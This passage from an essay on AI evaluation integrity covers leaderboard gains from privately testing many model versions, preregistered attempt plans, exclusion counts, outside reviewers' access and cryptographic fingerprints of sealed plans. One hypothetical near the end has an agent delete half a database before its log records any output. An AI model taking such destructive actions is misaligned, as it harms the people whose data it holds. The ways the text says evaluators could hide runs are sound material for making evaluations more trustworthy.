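The developer's gain depends on why the versions scored differently. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best one will score about two standard errors too high on average, or about ten points if the standard error is five. The operators can remove the part of the gain that comes from chance by calculating the published score only from votes that arrive after the release.

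But some of the differences between versions may be real. Voters may prefer one version's longer or friendlier answers, and choosing that version gives the developer a lasting advantage on the leaderboard. The score then accurately measures that version's popularity with these voters, but it may be a poor guide to the developer's models in general. A rival with a single attempt also had less chance to find a version that voters like. A fix based on the ERP convention would be for the leaderboard to report, next to each score, how many versions the developer tested.

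*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that developers who had more of the leaderboard's data could improve their results on a related test by up to 112%. Counting the versions wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from unequal access to practice material.

### Who can check

Anyone can check an evaluation if the evaluator releases the transcripts. Im published all 2,160, along with the code, prompts and original human labels, so another researcher can recalculate the results or try a different rule. The evaluator can also number all planned attempts before the first run. If the plan lists attempts 1 to 2,000 and the release contains 1,960 transcripts, readers can then see which 40 are missing.

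Even with released logs, readers can't tell whether the evaluator ran the test only once, because the evaluator could have discarded four runs and released the fifth. The company that hosts the model may have records of how many requests the evaluator sent, but when a developer tests its own model, the developer is usually also the host. Some transcripts are also unsafe to release, such as those of successful attacks on real software, and publishing test tasks lets later models learn the answers.

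Someone with access inside the company can check more. For example, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about the danger of AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers saw beyond the public text: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both the original and the updated review, each with an appendix on how they differ. An evaluator could keep its record of changes the same way.

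In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted further information that was important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful because redaction excludes information from the report, and readers need to know whether that information could have changed the conclusions.

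If a developer let outside evaluators work inside the company for a longer period, how much they could check would depend on their contract. Evaluators with an employee's access could search for discarded runs and unreported tests, which no outsider can do from published files. Evaluators with a narrower scope could check only the work within it, so the developer could move an awkward test outside that scope. Any right the company had to delay publication would also matter, because a report of 40 missing transcripts is much less useful months after the model's release.

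A right to redact is reasonable for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker, but exclusion counts are neither. A table like the one for models A and B reveals nothing about how a company trains its models, so the contract could bar the company in advance from redacting the number of planned, excluded and graded attempts. The evaluator could then publish these counts even if the transcripts have to stay secret.

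### What the protocol costs

Preregistration takes time up front, but Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators would have to do most of this work anyway, and that a plan can reveal problems before they pay for the runs. They advise against using their full protocol for very urgent evaluations, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods.

The exception for routine tests is less convincing when applied to exclusions. SWE-bench Verified was about as routine as an AI test gets, yet evaluators scored between 477 and 500 of its tasks. Planning also takes the least work for a routine test, because the evaluator can write the exclusion rules once and reuse them.

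Publicly registering the plan for a secret test may be too risky. A plan for testing dangerous skills could show a developer what to train for or give an attacker ideas. The evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the plan that changes if anyone alters the text. When a reviewer later sees the plan, they can recalculate the code to confirm that the text is the same. A match proves that the plan existed when the fingerprint was published, but an evaluator could publish fingerprints of several plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results. An outside body that holds all the sealed plans would be harder to fool.

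Exclusion rules can also go out of date. The first rule in the invented plan treats an attempt as never having begun if the log contains no output from the model. If the logging software records only written messages, a newer agent that runs commands before writing anything could delete half the database before the connection fails, and the rule would exclude the attempt. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to state when their findings will become obsolete, for example after a substantial change to the model. Exclusion rules need the same kind of expiry condition, and a short trial run with each new model would show whether they still work.

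Fixing every detail in advance would be a mistake. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that early commitments can be needlessly restrictive when researchers mainly want good predictions, and that registration doesn't guarantee that a study measures the right thing. An evaluator can leave most of the analysis open and still decide beforehand which attempts count, how many may be missing and how many times the whole test may be run.
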